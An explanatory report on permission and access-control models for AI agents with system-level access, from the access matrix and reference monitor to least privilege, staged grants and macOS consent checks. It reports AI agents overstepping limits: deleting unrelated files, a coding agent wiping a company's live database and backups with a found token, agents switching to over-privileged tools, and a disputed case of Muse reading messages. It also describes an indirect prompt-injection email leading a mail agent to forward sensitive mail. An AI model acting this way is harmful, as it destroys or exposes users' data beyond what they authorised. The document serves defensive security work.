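# Permission and access-control models for AI agents with system-level access

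## What an agent can reach on a computer, and how access control works

Access control determines which people and programs may use which files, devices and services, and what they may do with them. Its central ideas come from the 1960s and 1970s, when many people shared one computer and each had data the others were not supposed to see. Phones, web browsers and browser extensions use the same ideas. AI agents, which are language models that choose and carry out actions through tools to reach a user's goal, now run under the same rules, often on the laptop that holds a person's mail, invoices and passwords.

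An agent works in a loop. A surrounding program, the harness, gives the model a text containing the user's goal, a description of the available tools and a record of everything so far. The model writes either a final answer or a request for a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the text and passes the text back to the model. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or the harness stops it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to find mentions of an event in recent emails and save a summary to a file. That request can lead to a mail search, some retrievals and a write to the disk, without the user listing those steps. Because the model produces only text and every action starts in the harness, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a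 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, treats the harness as a natural place for monitoring and enforcement.

How much access control matters for an agent depends on its tools. A chatbot without tools can make mistakes only in its replies. An agent with system-level access can open and change files and run commands in a shell, the text interface through which a user can start almost any other program. If it uses a browser where the user is logged in, websites treat its clicks as the user's. Some agents can read the screen and move the pointer, which lets them use any open application. A scheduler lets an agent start work again later.

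Products with this kind of reach were on general sale by late 2026. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots, personal assistants inside ChatGPT, can sign in to websites through a password manager. *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Meta's Muse can work on a Mac with the user's files, messages, calendar, notes and mail in their own applications. *Meta launches Muse Code AI coding agent for macOS and Linux* (Hall, 2026) describes Muse Code as a coding agent that runs in the terminal, the window where users type shell commands.

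### The morning assistant

A small example shows most of the difficulties. Ben runs a business from his laptop. At seven each morning, an AI assistant on the laptop reads his new mail, files any invoices in a folder, checks a supplier's website for price changes and sends a summary to Alice, who keeps the accounts. Ben set this up once with a two-sentence instruction, and he is usually asleep when it runs.

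The job sounds modest, but it touches nine resources. The right-hand column below gives the effects that become possible if nothing narrows the access.

| Resource | What the job needs | What the same access could also bring about |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Start one run at seven | Add, move or cancel runs |
| Inbox and attachments | Read new messages | Read years of old mail; move or delete it |
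| Invoices folder | Create new files | Overwrite or remove earlier invoices |
| Browser session at the supplier | View prices | Place an order; change the delivery address |
| Stored supplier password | Sign in when the session has expired | Sign in at any other time |
| Address book | Look up Alice's address | Read or alter every other contact |
| Outgoing mail | Send one summary to Alice | Send anything to anyone in Ben's name |
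| The assistant's own memory | Note which invoices it has filed | Carry a false note into every later run |
| The model provider's servers | Process the mail and web pages | Keep a copy of whatever the assistant read |

Ben can undo some of these effects, such as a misfiled invoice. He cannot recall an email once it has reached Alice, and an order may already have shipped. The last row is easy to overlook, but it applies whenever the model runs on someone else's computers. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe a similar assistant that prepares a report from approved records. They count using a hosted service as a disclosure that needs its own permission, separate from permission to read the records.

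### Who may do what to which resource

A principal is a person, program or service on whose behalf an action happens and whose rights the system checks. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, whose vocabulary is still in use, calls a principal the unit of accountability. Ben, Alice and the assistant are all principals. A resource is something that needs protection, such as the inbox or the invoices folder. An operation is something a principal does to a resource, such as reading, creating or sending.

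Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, put these together in a table called the access matrix. Each row stands for a domain, meaning a context in which a program runs with certain powers, and each column for an object. A cell lists the operations that the row may perform on the column. In Lampson's own sample, one domain owns a file and may read and write it, and it has given two others the right to read. With principals as the rows, part of Ben's laptop might look like this:

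| | Inbox | Outgoing mail | Invoices folder | Tax records | Supplier account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | read, delete | send | read, create, delete | read, create, delete | view, order |
| Assistant | read | send to Alice | read, create | none | view |
| Alice | none | none | read | none | none |

Each entry in a cell is a permission, a rule that allows a specific operation on a specific resource, such as "the assistant may create files in the invoices folder." Ben's grant to the assistant is the assistant's whole row, together with any conditions he attaches, such as "mornings only." It is the part of his own authority that he has handed over. An approval is a person's explicit confirmation that lets one sensitive action go ahead or widens a grant. If the supplier has a discount that ends at noon and Ben taps "yes" to a single order, the assistant's last cell gains "order" for that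 purchase only. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought has become cheaper and checks the shop's price-match policy, but starts the refund request only after the user approves.

A principal's authority includes everything it can reach and bring about, directly or through others, so it is wider than the principal's row in the matrix. Alice has no permission on Ben's inbox, but the assistant may read the inbox and write to Alice, so it can show her any of Ben's mail. No cell in the matrix records that. Something similar seems to have happened to an early user of Muse. Jason Aten, an editor at *Inc.*, said he had given the assistant no access to his messages, yet it asked him about a conversation in them. When he pressed it, it replied that it had seen the notification previews, as Tsai relays from The Verge. A model's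 explanation of where its information came from is weak evidence, but this route is plausible because anything that can see notifications can read a good part of the messages behind them.

The matrix above also records only what Ben intends. On an ordinary laptop, the assistant may run under Ben's account, in which case the operating system checks Ben's row and ignores the assistant's narrower row.

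### Lists, guards and the reference monitor

Most cells in a real matrix are empty, and a single public file would need an entry for every principal on the machine, so systems rarely store the whole table. One alternative is to store each column with its object, as an access-control list. The list for the invoices folder would name Ben (read, create, delete), the assistant (read, create) and Alice (read), and a request from anyone else would fail. The other is to store each row with its principal, as a set of capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each name an object and carry the right to use it.

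An access-control list offers no protection if a program can pretend to be someone else. Lampson explains how to prevent this using an idealised system in which programs communicate only by messages. If program 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9, because the system adds the sender's number to the front. The sender cannot change that number, and knowing it does not help anyone impersonate the sender, because only the system can attach it.

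Saltzer and Schroeder picture a wall around each protected object, with a door in the wall and a guard who compares what the visitor presents with what the guard already knows. This guard is generally called a reference monitor. The standard account is Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, the report of a panel that advised the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the panel assumed that one of them might be hostile and already have a legitimate account. It proposed a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device. The mechanism must resist tampering, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

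These conditions are hard to meet, as the panel showed with a computer of the time, the Honeywell 635. Its hardware checked memory accesses to confine each user's program to its own area. But programs relied on the operating system, GCOS III, for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with that check switched off, so the check did not cover every access. GCOS III could not serve as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely.

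The same test is hard for some current designs to meet. Schenck (2026) reports in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* that Muse comes with a separate agent, Sentinel, which helps keep it from taking online actions the user has not approved. If Sentinel is a language model, as the word "agent" suggests, it may catch many unapproved actions, but nobody can analyse it completely in Anderson's sense. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests still lets through 1%, which an attacker can look for.

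Checking every access has a name of its own, complete mediation, and it is one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder drew from experience, since nobody then had a method for building a large system without flaws:

- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple. Normal use does not reveal an unwanted way in, so someone has to find it by inspection.
- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless a rule allows it. A mistake then tends to show up as a refusal, which people notice quickly.
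- Complete mediation: check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance.
- Open design: depend on secret keys or passwords and never on a secret mechanism.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys, so that one accident or deception is not enough.
- Least privilege: give each program and each user only the privileges the job needs.
- Least common mechanism: share as little machinery among users as possible, because every shared part is a potential path for information.
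- Psychological acceptability: make protection easy enough that people apply it correctly as a matter of routine.

They offered these as warnings, so a design that breaks one deserves a second look but is not automatically wrong. Complete mediation matters for Ben because systems often store the result of an earlier check to save time. If he revokes the assistant's access to the invoices folder on Tuesday, the system must not use an approval stored on Monday to allow Wednesday's run.

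### What sets an agent apart

The Air Force panel wanted to limit each program to the references authorised for the user it runs for. That works well when the program's behaviour depends on its code and its user's requests. But an agent chooses its steps at run time, reads untrusted text through the same channel as its instructions, and keeps working when nobody is watching.

An ordinary Android app has a fixed purpose, its developer picks permissions from a fixed set, and an analyst can compare those permissions with the code. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that with an agent there is no app or app developer, only a task in plain language that can change with the next message. For example, an assistant handling a supplier's invoice needs only the mail program if the invoice is attached, but it also needs the browser if the supplier sends a link. Least privilege calls for the smallest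 set of permissions that will do the job, and the user can't specify that set before knowing how the invoice will arrive.

In Lampson's system, every message arrived with the sender's number in front. The text in a model's context has no dependable equivalent, so orders and reading matter are mixed. Ben's request, the supplier's web page and a stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence of words. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may influence a decision from information that may authorise one. Ben's address book can show which Alice he meant, and the supplier's page can supply a price, but neither may authorise adding a second recipient for the summary. An operating system that receives only the request "send this message" cannot determine which text led to it.

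Indirect prompt injection exploits this. Someone places instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. (In a direct injection, the person typing to the system supplies the malicious text.) The Frontier Model Forum describes an email from an unknown sender that leads a mail agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them. The agent had permission to read the inbox and to send mail, so every access check could pass. The harm depends heavily on what the agent is allowed to access. An injection that achieves little against a tightly sandboxed agent can expose data or change systems if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials. Telling an agent to ignore all outside instructions would not work, because it needs some of them, such as the documentation that explains how to use a tool.

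Backup programs have run unattended at night for decades, but they do the same thing every night. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, recounts that Dots was promoted as letting ChatGPT keep working after the user closed the app, for instance by watching an internet bill and looking for a better deal when the price went up. The access decision then has to account for time. Zhou and Zhang list what can go wrong between a decision and its effect: a contact changes, a user withdraws an approval while a message waits in a queue, or a confirmation gets lost and the agent repeats an action that had succeeded. A lost confirmation would only send Alice the same summary twice. But if Alice left the firm on Thursday, Friday's summary would still go to her at seven unless the system checked the grant again when sending it.

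## Least privilege when the steps are not known in advance

Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its job needs. A grant of permissions must be sufficient to finish the job and minimal, meaning that no smaller grant would be sufficient. Both requirements depend on what counts as the job. This hardly matters for a program with one fixed purpose, but an agent's job could mean everything the agent is for, its current task, the plan it has chosen for that task, or the step it is on.

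A program gets the broadest permissions when its job is defined as everything it is meant to do. An assistant that files invoices today may book travel tomorrow, so permissions that cover all its tasks exceed what any one of them needs. Excess permissions were common before AI agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of several cloud platforms, which found that users and programs used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, 99.8% of which had more access than they needed.

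Permissions granted for each task can be much narrower. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but it needs no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, narrows permission to a single operation. A request to send Bob $100 should authorise only that transfer, whereas current web authorisation typically grants permission to make transfers in general.

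Tasks change, though. If the GitLab user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs the comment box, and by then it has read text written by other people. Wiping the agent's context before working out the new permissions would be safe but would erase what the agent had learned.

Even within a single task, an agent may need a permission only briefly. Ben's assistant may need the supplier password for a few seconds at 7:05, and any access to it at 7:10 is surplus. *CreepScope* (2026) measures this surplus by replaying fixed sequences of actions and counting the steps at which an agent can still reach something it has no further use for. It counts permissions the agent had finished with separately from those it never needed. Leftover access appeared in all three domains tested, in runs where nothing had gone wrong.

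### Two plans for one morning

The choice of plan comes before all of this, because it determines which permissions the task will need. Zhou and Zhang write the requirement as a search for a plan π that satisfies

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

Here g is the user's goal, q is the lowest acceptable quality, and Π_q(g) is the set of plans that reach g with quality at least q. A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires, and G is the set that the current grant allows. In words, the agent should find a plan that reaches the goal with acceptable quality and requires no permissions outside the grant.

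Ben's assistant has to report price changes, so it needs an earlier price to compare with today's. It could look up the prices it saved in its memory yesterday (the note plan), or it could search Ben's old mail for past invoices and send them to an online service that extracts the figures (the archive plan). Suppose Ben's grant covers new mail but not old mail, and allows no uploads to other companies.

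| Permission | Note plan | Archive plan | In Ben's grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read new mail | needed | needed | yes |
| Create files in the invoices folder | needed | needed | yes |
| View the supplier's prices | needed | needed | yes |
| Read its own notes | needed | not needed | yes |
| Read old mail | not needed | needed | no |
| Upload invoices to the extraction service | not needed | needed | no |
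| Send the summary to Alice | needed | needed | yes |

Both plans give Alice the same summary, but only the note plan stays within the grant. Suppose a permission tool receives only the archive plan and removes any permissions that plan doesn't need. It removes none, because the plan uses all six. The resulting request is minimal for that plan but includes more access than the task needs. If Ben sees only that request, he will reasonably conclude that the job requires his old mail.

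On the first morning the assistant has no notes, so the note plan fails and no acceptable plan fits the grant. Zhou and Zhang list three options for the system: propose a limited change to the grant, such as access to last month's messages from this one supplier, offer a smaller result, such as today's prices without the changes, or ask Ben what he wants.

The condition A(π) ⊆ G limits A(π) but does not make G small. If the assistant runs with all of Ben's rights, as programs on a laptop often do, every plan Ben could carry out satisfies the condition. Even if the agent chooses the note plan, it can still use the rest of G if it later departs from that plan, unless the system shrinks the grant to match the plan.

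### When no grant is the smallest

Even when the plan is settled, more than one set of permissions may qualify as "least". Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, checked this against Microsoft's and Google's published tables of which permissions authorise which operations. The Microsoft tables cover Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft mail, files, Teams chats and managed devices. Xu counts one grant as smaller than another only if the second allows everything the first does and more. By that test, 29.8% to 33.3% of the Graph tasks, depending on the type of authorisation, had at least two minimal grants with neither contained in the other. The figure for Google was 3.2%.

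In one of the Google cases, the task is to read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, and either of two permissions is enough. One allows 286 operations across 10 services, and 144 of those operations change something. The other, which Google labels read-only, allows 565 operations across 27 services, and 61 of those change something by Xu's count. The read-only permission would suit someone worried about damage, though someone more worried about exposure might choose the other. Minimal grants for the same task can differ greatly in how many operations they allow. For editing a message in a Teams channel, one allows 6 and another allows 265.

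Xu generated the tasks from the vendors' groupings of operations, so the percentages describe the permission catalogues and may not reflect how often a working agent runs into the problem. The mechanism is real either way, and Xu's remedy is to show the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

### Turning a task into rules

Enforcing a task's permissions requires a source of rules and a place to check them. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) leaves the rules to the user and concentrates on the checking. Sharma and Grossman object that an agent asked to add one event to a calendar usually gets access to the whole calendar. In AC4A, each application represents its contents as a tree. A calendar might divide into years, months and days, so that permission for December 2026 covers every day of that month. Each permission pairs a branch of the tree with an action, typically read, write or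 create. Because "create" is separate from "write", an agent can be allowed to add events without being able to change existing ones. Ben wants the same arrangement for the files in his invoices folder.

The check happens each time the agent calls a tool or acts on a web page:

1. AC4A intercepts the request before it takes effect.
2. Code supplied by the application works out which resources and actions the request needs, using the operation and its arguments.
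3. For each action, AC4A starts with the needed resources and subtracts whatever the user's permissions for that action cover.
4. The request goes ahead only if nothing remains for any action.

Suppose Ben's mail program organised messages by date in the same way, and the assistant had permission to read those from 1 and 2 December. If it asks to read everything from 1 to 3 December, subtracting the permitted dates leaves 3 December, so AC4A refuses the request. Write permission for 3 December would not help, because permission for one action never covers another.

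The application's code also performs the subtraction. Sharma and Grossman say the check stays safe as long as this code never returns resources outside the original need. That condition is too weak, since code that always returned an empty set would meet it and let every request through. The code must also never drop a resource that the user's permissions don't cover. If it instead keeps resources that the permissions do cover, AC4A blocks some legitimate requests but exposes nothing.

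AC4A treats the agent as untrusted but trusts the applications and the person who grants permissions. It can't control what an agent infers from permitted data. For example, an agent allowed to see only this week's calendar may find an event marked "weekly" and infer that it will recur next week. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate the system on a game of tic-tac-toe and on a flight booking that involves Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. Two case studies can show that such rules work across real applications, but not how often everyday tasks would fail under them.

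Progent, another published system, checks the tool call and its arguments. A rule might allow the assistant's send-mail tool to run only if the recipient is Alice. Progent can narrow its rules automatically as work proceeds, but it widens them only with approval. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) describes its reported overhead as low, with agents still largely able to finish their tasks. A rule about arguments relies on knowing what the tool does with them. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool can start forwarding data to an outside service without any change to its name or accepted arguments. The call would still pass the rule, but the data would go somewhere the user never approved.

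Conseca generates a policy for each task, using only context that someone has designated as trusted. For Ben, that context might include his instruction and his address book, but not the morning's mail. Text in an email then cannot cause the policy to allow a second recipient. But the policy also cannot reflect facts that appear only in the mail, such as the supplier having sent a link this time instead of an attachment.

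MiniScope takes a proposed plan and works out which OAuth scopes it needs. These scopes are the named bundles of rights that services such as Gmail offer to outside programs. According to Xu, MiniScope maps which scopes contain which others across ten applications, then solves an optimisation problem to find the minimal set that covers the plan. The user approves the set, and an intermediary keeps the reusable credentials out of the agent's hands. If two sets are both minimal, the scoring model picks one, and the user isn't told there was a choice. MiniScope also optimises only for the plan it is given, so if the agent proposes the archive plan, MiniScope finds the minimal set for that plan without considering others.

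### Models as authors of the rules

An enforcement mechanism applies a bad rule as reliably as a good one. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a literature review, found that the enforcement papers it covered all assumed a correct policy written by a trustworthy author. None examined the case where a hurried author grants too much access because a narrower rule takes more work to write.

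Having a model write the policy would save that work. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, tested this idea with AuthBench, a set of 120 realistic command-line tasks. Each model saw a task and its environment and had to list which files the agent should be able to read, write or execute. Human reviewers had checked the correct permissions, and programs tested whether the task and an attack could each succeed under the model's policy.

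The leading models often wrote policies that left out permissions the task required and also granted access that was unused or sensitive. Telling a model to be a bit stricter or a bit looser therefore wouldn't fix the problem. Letting the models reason for longer didn't fix it either. Each became more consistent in its own type of error, with some writing broad policies that exposed too much and others writing tight ones that broke the task.

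Yan and colleagues attribute this to asking for all permissions at once, since a single answer must include every necessary permission and reject every unnecessary one. They instead have the model walk through the task and list every permission it might need, then question each entry. Success on sensitive tasks rose by up to 15.8% for the models that had been too strict, and attacks succeeded less often against every model they evaluated.

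### What tight permissions cost

Davidovich and colleagues measured what agents lose under strict rules. They ran 12 coding agents on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and used Linux to enforce the restrictions. In the open setting, an agent had full administrator rights and an unrestricted network. In the strictest setting, it ran as an ordinary user, could write only to a small workspace, and could connect only to listed sites.

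All 12 agents solved fewer tasks and cost more to run under the strictest rules. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its average cost per task rose by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, while its average cost per task rose by only 21.4%.

The researchers also checked which of the 89 tasks were still possible under the strictest rules. The benchmark's own solution worked for 50. It failed for another 32, but the researchers wrote a different solution for each that complied. The remaining seven were impossible because they required something the rules forbade. In Zhou and Zhang's terms, the usual plan for each of the 32 tasks needed permissions outside the grant, but another adequate plan stayed within it.

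Seven tasks out of 89 can account for at most 7.9 of the 18.3 points Claude Sonnet 5 lost, so much of its loss came from tasks it could still have done. One likely reason is that nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they encountered them as ordinary errors. Most of the additional failures were runs that timed out or ended in a wrong solution. The restrictions were also the same for every task. Permissions fitted to each task might reduce the loss, if someone could write them correctly.

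### Choosing the more powerful tool

An agent can stay within its granted permissions and still use more power than it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports that across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 models chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, a finding cited by Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa.

Each scenario in the ToolPrivBench test offers six tools that can each complete the task, three ordinary and three with broader powers. In one scenario, the agent must record that an employee has a new manager. It can use the normal personnel system, which validates and logs the change, or write straight to the database. The ordinary tools return a temporary error on the first call, such as a failed connection, and work on the second. A scenario counts against the agent if it uses a tool with broader powers within five turns while an ordinary one remains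 untried.

The 30% therefore includes cases where the agent chose a powerful tool immediately and cases where it switched to one after another tool failed. For some models, switching accounts for most of the cases. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after one tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. Its overall rate stayed below 10%, as did those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5, while the small model Qwen3-8B reached 64.9%. Switching is arguably more worrying, because network services often fail briefly and such failures don't show which permissions the agent needs.

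General safety training did not reliably help. Yang and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to refuse harmful requests. Its score for harmful behaviour had fallen from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices had risen from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at over-privileged choices worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%.

An easier remedy is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran all 544 scenarios on eight models with a short label on each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The labels cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, but labels in the same format that gave a typical response time did not reduce them.

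On most models, though, the labels alone mainly delayed the use of powerful tools. The agents tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one, even though retrying any ordinary tool would have worked. Adding an instruction to prefer the least privilege helped more. In the best case, the share of scenarios completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

Newer models have not clearly stopped choosing more privilege than they need. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that FORTIS, a similar test of ten models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, found substantial over-privilege. In Xu's study, by contrast, six frontier models chose among grants that were all sufficient and picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But Xu had told them to take the grant with the least additional authority, and no tool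 failed during the test. Even under these conditions, in 22.1% of decisions another option matched or beat their choice on all four measures of risk.

### Damage without an attacker

Excess permissions can do harm even when everyone means well. *Overeager Coding Agents* describes agents that went beyond a harmless request, for instance by deleting unrelated files, wiping an old backup of credentials or rewriting settings the user had never mentioned. The *Balkanization* review cites a measurement in which the rate of such behaviour in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, went from 0.0% to 17.1% when only the wording of the prompt changed. Users can hardly rely on an agent to stay within a request when its behaviour depends so much on phrasing.

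The company PocketOS lost its production database this way in April 2026. According to NHI Mgmt Group's *coding agent sandboxing does not solve authority isolation*, an AI coding agent came across a token for Railway, a cloud hosting service, in the company's code. The token carried more permissions than it should have, and the agent used it to delete the live data and the backups in nine seconds.

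An access matrix for that agent might have listed only permission to read and edit the code. But the code contained the token, which could be used to delete the database, so the agent could delete it too, even if nobody had meant to allow that. NHI Mgmt Group argues that a sandbox gives little protection here, because it confines the machine but does not limit what an agent can do elsewhere with valid credentials. A token without delete rights would have prevented the deletion, and one limited to live data would at least have spared the backups. Nobody could have intervened during those nine seconds, so the limit had to be in place beforehand.

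### Granting permissions in stages

A serious objection to all of this is that nobody knows exactly which permissions an agent needs until the work is under way. The supplier's invoice, for example, may arrive as an attachment or as a link. The problem is older than agents. Xu notes that Fred Schneider argued in 2003 that nobody can compute the minimum set of permissions in general. On this view, any permissions Ben fixes in advance will be too narrow on some mornings and too broad on most others.

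Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a token of the older, broad type. It can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. GitHub also offers tokens limited to reading a single repository, but the user may next ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and then to work on a different repository.

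Zhou and Zhang propose granting permissions in stages, because finding out which plan will work often takes less access than carrying it out. The user first authorises limited exploration. The agent then searches for a plan that fits the existing grant and requests any further access separately. Ben's assistant would start with permission to read the morning's mail. If the supplier had sent a link, the assistant would then ask to open that one page. Ben no longer has to predict all the access the assistant will need that morning, because each request is for a step it already has a reason to take.

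Xu tested whether granting the narrowest sufficient permission at each step adds up to more access than the whole workflow needs, using 23,448 artificial workflows of two to eight operations on Google services. In 98.8% to 99.5% of cases, the step-by-step choices led to the smallest grant for the whole workflow. Google divides its permissions finely, so the result may not carry over to services with coarser ones.

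Staging also has weaknesses. Letting an agent look around already gives it access, and once it has read Ben's mail, that can't be undone. The text it reads may come from an attacker and may influence its next request, so Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa recommend building the explanation shown to the user from trusted records rather than the agent's account. Someone also has to answer the requests, and people who face many of them tend to approve them without much thought.

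Their own proposal, elastic least privilege, is meant to reduce the number of permission requests. The agent starts with a small, permanent baseline of permissions. The owner also sets an envelope of extra permissions that the agent can obtain without asking, but only as temporary leases. Each lease draws on a budget that refills over time. When a lease expires or the budget runs out, the extra permissions disappear, whatever the agent does. A ceiling rules out certain combinations altogether. In the main example, no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change things.

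Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the cost per minute is

cost = s × (sum of the weights of the extra permissions), where s = 1 / (1 − φ)

Reading has weight 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The fraction φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already has. An agent that has read public issues has taken in untrusted input, so φ is 1/3 and the multiplier s is 1.5. Reading the code of a public repository then uses 1.5 units a minute. Writing to that repository adds an outward channel, which raises φ to 2/3 and s to 3, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. If the session then asked for private data, the system would refuse outright. The session keeps each of these properties after the permission expires, because the agent may still have what it read in memory.

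The prices are meant to reward an agent for requesting permissions late and returning them early. In the paper's worked example, an agent repairing a build reads first, requests write access only after it has found the fault, and gives up both permissions as soon as it finishes. It spends 93 units and has write access for six minutes. Requesting both permissions upfront for 20 minutes would have cost 240 units. These numbers come from a short simulation whose parameters the researchers chose for illustration, so they explain the arithmetic but are not evidence that real agents would behave this way. The labelling experiment on ToolPrivBench, which the same three researchers ran with Vallati, tested part of that question and found that agents respond only partly to visible costs.

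The budget limits how much extra authority an agent can hold and for how long, but not the harm it can do in that time. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa acknowledge that a leak can take seconds, and would forbid irreversible actions or require approval for each use. They also assume that every route to a resource passes through the component that issues the leases. The token at PocketOS was already in the code, so neither a lease nor a budget would have applied to it.

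## Operating-system permissions when the agent runs as the user

A narrow grant protects Ben only if something enforces it. On an ordinary laptop, the operating system enforces the rights of user accounts, and a program normally runs under the account of whoever started it. Suppose Ben starts his assistant from his own account and one of its tools makes this request:

`open("/Users/ben/Documents/Tax/2025.pdf", O_RDONLY)`

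The request names a file and an operation, in this case reading. It contains no proof of any right to the file and nothing about the task. The kernel, the core of the operating system, supplies the rest:

1. It takes the user ID attached to the program. The program inherited that ID from whatever started it, in a chain that goes back to Ben's login.
2. It looks up the file's owner and permission settings. On macOS and Linux, these state separately what the owner, a group of users and everyone else may do.
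3. The ID matches the owner, so the owner's settings apply, and they allow reading.
4. It gives the program a handle through which to read the file.

A program that Ben starts runs as him, so it can open the tax file just by naming it. Rights that a program can use this way are called ambient authority. Under a capability system, the program would need to receive a reference to the file from someone entitled to pass it on. The file's permissions can keep out Alice, if she has an account on the same laptop, but not a program that Ben starts.

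That was reasonable on shared computers, where the main danger was other people and a user's programs did roughly what the user had typed. An agent chooses files while it runs, and something it has just read may influence the choice, so it could open any file Ben can. The system checks writing and deleting in the same way, so a mistake by the agent can also destroy anything Ben could.

### Checks on the app as well as the user

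Apple has added a second check that depends on the app. MacRumors' *Apple Details Upcoming Privacy and Security Protections in macOS Mojave* (2018) describes its early form, in which apps needed the user's express consent before reading the mail database, message history, Safari data or backups. According to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*, the system began enforcing consent for file access in macOS 10.15, released in 2019. This requirement covers files in places such as the Documents and Desktop folders.

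macOS uses a mechanism called Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC), which keeps a database of which apps may use which kinds of data. To open a protected file, an app must pass the ordinary ownership check and also have a suitable entry in the database. If the app has no such entry, macOS asks the user for permission or denies access. An agent running as the user could therefore still be unable to read that user's messages.

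Full Disk Access removes most of that protection with one setting. Apple defines it as access to all files on the Mac, including data from Mail, Messages, Safari and Home, as well as backups and some administrative settings. Users have given it to many kinds of software. In *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, Voorhees (2026) found he had granted it to app launchers, a news reader and a Madden football game.

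Terminal, the Mac's built-in command window, often has Full Disk Access too. When macOS checks consent, it generally treats a command started in Terminal as part of Terminal. If Ben gave Terminal Full Disk Access so that a backup script would work, a coding agent he starts there a year later also has that access.

Android separates apps more strongly by giving each one its own user ID in the underlying Linux system, so one app cannot normally open another's private files. Since Android 6, released in 2015, apps have also had to ask for sensitive permissions, such as access to the camera or contacts, while they are running. Notification access is a separate setting that lets an app read other apps' notifications. A smartwatch's companion app, for example, needs it to show messages on the watch.

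Microsoft addressed ambient authority more directly in a Windows feature it released to testers in late 2025. Its support page *Experimental Agentic Features* described a separate account for each agent and an agent workspace, a second desktop session that runs alongside the user's own. An administrator had to turn the feature on, and agents then needed the user's consent to access personal folders such as Documents, Downloads and Pictures.

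An agent with its own account has its own row in the access matrix, and the kernel checks that row instead of Ben's. The choices are still coarse. If Ben keeps his invoices and tax records in Documents, giving the agent access to that folder gives it access to both. And if he signs in to the supplier's website inside the agent's workspace, the supplier will treat the agent's clicks as his.

### The dispute over Muse and Messages

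Meta's Muse became a public test case for per-app consent soon after its launch in September 2026. Jason Aten wrote in *Inc.* that it had read his private messages on a Mac without permission. AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) repeated the accusation in stronger terms, saying that Muse uploaded past and present messages even after a user had told it not to.

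*Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) reports conflicting accounts of Muse's access to Messages. Aten said he had explicitly declined to connect Messages, but later found it enabled in Muse's settings. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that Muse can read the messages only if both Full Disk Access in macOS and the Messages Connector in Muse are on.

Two outside developers checked the macOS part. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes adding test code to his own Mac app, which, like Muse, runs outside Apple's app sandbox. The code tried to open the Messages database, and macOS blocked it because the app lacked Full Disk Access. He then tried to reach the database by having his app control Terminal. macOS showed a prompt asking him to confirm this, which he thinks Aten would have noticed.

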